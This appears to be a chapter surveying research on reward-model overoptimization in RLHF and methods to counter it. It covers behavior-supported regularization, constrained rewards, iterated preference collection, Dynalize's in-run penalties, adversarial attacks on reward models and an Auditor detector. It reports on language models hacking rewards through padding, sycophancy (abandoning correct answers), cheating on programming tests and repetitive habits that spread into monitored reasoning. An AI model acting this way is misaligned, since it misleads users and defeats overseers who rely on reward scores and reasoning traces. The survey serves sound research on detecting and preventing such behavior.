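The KL penalty measures distance from the starting policy, but distance from the reward model's training data matters more. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restricts the policy to text that resembles those data. Its method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), gives the reward model a second output that predicts the next token in the responses it was trained on. A token counts as supported if this output gives it a probability above zero. Language models give every token some probability, so in practice the rule needs a small cutoff.

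BSPO then changes the reward predictions of PPO's extra network. It gives the lowest possible value to any unsupported token the policy picks, so the policy learns to avoid such tokens but can move freely among supported ones. Dai and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, the policy keeps improving until it reaches the highest reward available without unsupported tokens.

The proxy and gold models agreed on 75.9% of pairs of responses collected during training when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones. In ordinary training, the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply as overoptimization began.

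They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against three proxies with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters, using an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Most of the other methods, including ensembles, led to overoptimization. Under BSPO, the gold reward kept rising with every proxy. It also rose at KL divergences where policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty were already getting worse.

This is good evidence that the policy's distance from its start is a crude substitute for how familiar its outputs are to the reward model. But as in some of the ensemble experiments, the gold model also labeled the training pairs. If human labelers favor padded answers, padding can consist entirely of supported tokens, and BSPO would let the policy exploit it. BSPO also relies on PPO's extra network, which GRPO doesn't have.

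### Stopping each reward at a chosen level

Developers can also limit the score itself. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) first find each reward's proxy point, the level beyond which quality declines. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. The gold reward was an average of other text metrics.

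When the policy trained on either reward alone, the gold reward rose and then fell. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best combination of reward levels differed from the levels at which the gold reward peaked when each was trained alone. A developer who combines several rewards therefore can't find the limit for each one separately.

One version of the method keeps the policy as close to its start as possible while requiring each reward to reach its proxy point. It does this by optimizing

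−KL(π ‖ π_start) + Σ μᵢ · (vᵢ − θᵢ),

where vᵢ is the policy's average for reward i, θᵢ is the proxy point and μᵢ is an adjustable weight. The weight rises while the reward is below its target and falls when the reward is above it. It can become negative, which pushes an excessive reward back down. A fixed KL penalty, by contrast, keeps trading distance for reward at the same price, however high the reward has climbed.

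Moskovitz and colleagues report that their constrained methods improved the gold reward. But finding the proxy points requires gold measurements, which at first came from several complete training runs. They also developed a version that searches for the points during a single run, using periodic gold measurements. For a non-verifiable task, people or a separate judge would have to provide those measurements.

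Dai and colleagues included a constrained method of this kind in their comparison. It held the proxy reward near the chosen level, but the gold reward continued to change. This can happen because policies with the same average proxy score can differ in quality, and fixing the average doesn't stop training from moving between them.

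## Changing the reward while training runs

Limiting how far the policy moves, or how high its score may rise, does not correct errors in the score. While the score stays fixed, every training step gives the policy another chance to find an error, and an exploit that works once keeps working until the run ends. Developers can instead correct the score as errors appear. One correction is rarely enough, because another exploit can soon replace the first, as it did in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues see updating the evaluator alongside the policy as an important remedy, because the policy's responses drift away from the kind of text on which the evaluator is reliable.

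### New preferences on the latest responses

The oldest version of this idea is to keep collecting human preferences during training. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) did this while training simulated robots and Atari players, asking people to choose between short video clips. When the researchers fitted the reward model only to clips from the start of training, it performed poorly. In Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

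*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) applied the same cycle to language models. Crowdworkers compared responses from the best policy so far. The researchers added these comparisons to the old ones, then trained a new reward model and a new policy. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting policies. According to *RLHF Workflow* (2024), this work on Claude and similar work on Llama 2 showed that repeatedly collecting comparisons can significantly improve a model.

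Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how the cycle affects overoptimization. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 410 million and proxies with as few as 70 million. In each of four rounds, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labeled pairs of those answers, and the researchers fitted a new proxy and ran 6,000 steps of PPO.

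In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at such distances. It did so even when the proxy learned only from the newest comparisons, so the benefit came partly from fresher data, not just more data. Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. But the gains shrank after three rounds, and every variant still showed some overoptimization after four.

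The safest choice was to restart the policy from its original checkpoint in every round. When the researchers instead continued training the previous round's policy, the damage carried over, and the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Correcting the score may therefore not fix a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in a commercial product, Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team produced 15 versions of the model and kept refitting its reward models to new comparisons. The reward models quickly went out of date. On comparisons from live chats, the September 2024 reward model agreed with 60.8% of labels in its own latest batch but only 50.0% to 51.3% in the next three, about the rate expected from guessing. Each refitted model agreed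 with 62.8% to 66.9% of labels in its own new batch. The users' conversations also changed between batches, so the policy's drift may not explain the whole drop.

Version 12 still overfitted its reward model. The reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but in a test with real users, activity per active user fell by 2.9%. Emoji use also jumped, and the team corrected this in later versions by changing the annotation guidelines and the training data. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning. User activity is a doubtful measure of quality, since flattery can also keep people talking. The cycle corrects the reward model only between versions, so the scoring is still fixed during each run.

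### Writing penalties during the run

Baldo and colleagues correct the reward while the policy is training. Their method, Dynalize, leaves the preference model as it is and trains the policy on

training reward = r − λ · (number of active penalties the response triggers),

where r is the preference model's score and λ is 0.5. A response that scores 2.0 but triggers three penalties gets 0.5, so it loses to a plainer response that scores 1.0 and triggers none. The list of penalties starts empty and changes as follows:

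1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 responses from the previous step, two for each of 16 prompts. It sees their scores and whether each was above or below its group's average.
2. It looks for flaws in the above-average responses, because training already discourages the others. It describes each flaw so that a judge can recognize it in a single response.
3. A proposed penalty needs examples from at least two prompts. A second check discards it if an active penalty already covers the same flaw. At most one new penalty joins the list each time.
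4. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every response in training against the whole list in one pass.
5. A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled responses triggers it any more.

The proposals run in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for them.

With samples this small, the method can react to an exploit only after it has begun to spread. If a pattern occurs in 1% of responses, independently of the prompt, the chance that it appears under two different prompts in one sample is about 4%. At 5% of responses the chance is 47%, and at 20% it is 99%. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot prevent an exploit from emerging.

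A penalty can also be added too late to help. Training subtracts the group's mean reward, as in GRPO, so if all 16 responses to a prompt trigger the same penalty, it cancels out. The penalty works only while some responses in the group still lack the flaw. Training omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so each penalty keeps its weight of half a point.

### Results on counseling and stories

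Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen policy for 200 steps on each of two tasks. In the first, the policy wrote a counselor's next reply to a patient, and the preference model based on clinical psychologists' judgments scored it. In the second, the policy wrote short stories, and a preference model based on people's choices between stories scored them.

The gold measures were external benchmarks. In MindEval, the policy talks to 50 simulated patients, and a judge rates each conversation from 1 to 6. In EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a judge grades 96 stories, and the final score ranges from 0 to 100.

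| Task and reward | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Preference model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling, preference model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counseling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| Stories, preference model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When the preference model was the only reward, its score kept rising while the benchmark score peaked and then fell. The penalties raised the peak on both tasks, so they did more than slow the policy down. They also made the later decline about 60% smaller. Some of the remaining decline may be chance, because the highest of many noisy measurements usually overstates the true value. But 200 steps are too few to show whether quality would have kept falling.

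MindEval rates five aspects of counseling, and the penalties helped on all of them. About half of the overall advantage late in training came from the aspect that covers whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates, which is where penalties for repeated habits should help most. On that aspect, the policy scored 3.66 with the penalties and 2.52 without.

The counseling result comes from one run with each reward, and Deng and colleagues found large differences between repeated runs of the same training setup. Baldo and colleagues compared Dynalize only with the preference model alone. A run with all the penalties active from the first step would have shown how much updating the reward during training contributes.

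### Exploits other than length

The model that proposed the penalties found 20 flaws in the counseling run and 15 in the story run. The table lists some of them, with the step at which each penalty was accepted.

| Task | Step | Penalized behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Counseling | 5 | Telling patients what they have realized before they say so |
| Counseling | 37 | Asking two or more questions at once |
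| Counseling | 47 | Opening with filler such as "Okay, so" |
| Counseling | 97 | Turning the conversation into a menu of options |
| Stories | 15 | Fragments of garbled text |
| Stories | 25 and 45 | Continuing far past the natural ending |
| Stories | 40 | Raising the stakes to a cosmic scale |
| Stories | 95 | An opponent who changes sides after one short speech |

The proposing model had help finding some of these exploits, because its instructions named excessive length, stacked questions and formulaic openings as typical ones. But a fixed correction for length would have missed most of the list.

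In a test on 1,000 new conversations, the final counseling policy trained without penalties showed at least one of the 20 flaws in over 90% of its replies. The average reply showed more than four, nearly three times as many as at the start of training. With the penalties, the average was below two.

Many of these habits, such as opening with "Okay", are harmless in a single reply. When the preference model was the only reward, the share of replies that opened this way grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, the share grew in the same way until a penalty explicitly covered that opening. The story policy came to use one theme whatever the prompt, and by the end almost all its stories contained the word "galactic".

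In one example, a patient says that irritation "kinda took over". The policy trained without penalties generates a reply that opens with "Okay", followed by a retelling of the patient's week, three exercises and a question about which one feels workable. The policy trained with penalties generates a question about what happened in that moment.

The habits also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the preference model never scores. In the story run without penalties, the share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues suggest that because the answer is conditioned on the reasoning, patterns rewarded in the answer transfer to the reasoning. Developers read this reasoning to monitor models, and they may learn less from it when it is repetitive.

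Other systems make similar corrections to rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes DR Tulu, which keeps adding negative rules for exploits that appear during training. *AMARIS* (2026) also keeps a record of past exploits and penalizes them more heavily if they return. Dynalize keeps no such record, and in the story run its penalty for excessive length dropped off the list and had to be added again at step 45.

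### Fixing the reward model with the same evidence

A simpler plan is to teach the reward model about the cataloged exploits and start again. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counseling. They built about 15,000 new pairs from replies in the training run and added them to the original 30,000. In each new pair, the preferred reply triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter, while the rejected reply to the same prompt triggered at least one penalty.

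The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test pairs (78.6% compared with 78.5%). When a policy was trained on it without penalties, the MindEval score again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. In a run with Dynalize on the new reward model, most of the 15 penalties were different. One was for curt replies such as "Night.", possibly because many of the new pairs had taught the reward model to avoid padding. The policy also went back to asking several questions at once, so retraining had not fully removed even a known exploit.

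This result fits the experiments of Wolf and colleagues, in which each round of retraining reduced overoptimization but none ended it. The result covers only one round, however, and a language model chose the rejected replies. New judgments from psychologists might have worked better.

Longer conversations did not prevent reward hacking either. In the main experiment, the policy wrote a single reply to an existing conversation, so the preference model could not detect repetition across the policy's replies. The researchers therefore had the policy write up to four replies to a simulated patient and rewarded the average score. If three earlier replies began with "Okay", a preference model could in principle give a lower score to a fourth that did the same. The MindEval score still rose and then fell when the preference model was the only source of reward, but it stayed high when penalties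 were added. Some of the exploits were the same as before.

### Searching for exploits before training

Adversarial methods look for a reward model's errors deliberately, before the real policy can find them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a separate policy to attack the reward model. Let r₁ be the score from the reward model under attack and r₂ the score from another reward model. The attacking policy earns

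r₁ − λ · r₂ if r₁ is above the average for ordinary responses to the prompt, and r₁ − C otherwise,

where C is large enough to make the second case always worse. The best attack is a response that the first model rates above average and the second rates very low. With λ between 8 and 12, lowering the second score pays far more than raising the first.

The attacks worked on three leading reward models, with 27 billion, 70 billion and 340 billion parameters. Human judges rated the attacking response worse than an ordinary one in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively. The first model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the second to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation.

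The researchers then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each preferring an ordinary response to an attack, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attacks no longer succeeded. Policies trained on the new reward model stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as under ordinary training. In a test with a gold model, their best result was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was to delay reward hacking.

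This kind of attack can't find an error that both reward models share. If both overrate long answers, a long answer gets a high r₂, so the attacker gets little reward for it. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks also made the final policy worse, possibly because the attacks were too similar to each other.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train the attacker and a detector against each other. The attacking policy, the Hacker, seeks high scores without detection. The Auditor, a small network, reads the reward model's internal state and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The real policy then trains on

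r · A^γ,

with γ set to 2 for most tasks. At the Auditor's average value for genuine responses, 0.89, a response keeps 79% of its reward. At its average for exploits, 0.21, it keeps about 4%. The reward model's own scores barely separated the same two groups, averaging 0.91 and 0.89. As with other multiplicative corrections, the score must not be negative, or detection would raise the reward.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B trained with PPO. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and gaming means cheating on programming tests.

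| Reward | Sycophancy | Average length, in tokens | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Ordinary reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The Auditor reduced all three exploits the most, and policies trained with it also did better on measures of usefulness. Beigi and colleagues say it outperformed the retrained reward model because it monitors continuously. But they freeze the Auditor before the real policy starts training, so neither defense adapts to new exploits during the run. The Auditor probably did better instead because it looks for exploits in the internal state, where they are easier to detect than in the score.

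There is some evidence that the Auditor can detect exploits it was not trained on. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut average response length from 347 to 178 tokens, though it reduced gaming much less, from 61.3% to 48.2%. The Auditor is hard to train for open-ended tasks, because the researchers checked the examples of genuine responses against a task-specific measure of the truth, and a task such as writing a letter of condolence has no such measure.

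### The price of a second model

These defenses all add work. Dynalize's judge has to check 102,400 responses over 200 steps of 512 responses each. Bukharin and colleagues needed 672 hours of computing on A100 processors, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Dynalize avoids retraining the reward model and restarting the policy, but it has to use its judge in every new training run.

The added models can also be wrong about what counts as a flaw. The counseling score came from psychologists, but a language model wrote the penalties. Some penalize explaining why a technique works or softening a question, which a good counselor may sometimes do. If both the proposing model and the judge miss an exploit, it never gets a penalty, and training then favors it over the exploits they recognize. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other until the reward hacking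 is harder to detect but still present.

The benchmarks have the same weakness. GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, played the patients in MindEval and graded the results, so the penalties may have trained the policy to produce what GLM 5.2 scores highly. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models regrade the counseling conversations. The advantage late in training was 0.46 and 0.64 points with these judges, compared with 0.45 with GLM 5.2, so a bias specific to GLM 5.2 is unlikely to explain it. But the patients were still simulated, and GLM 5.2 was the only judge of the stories.
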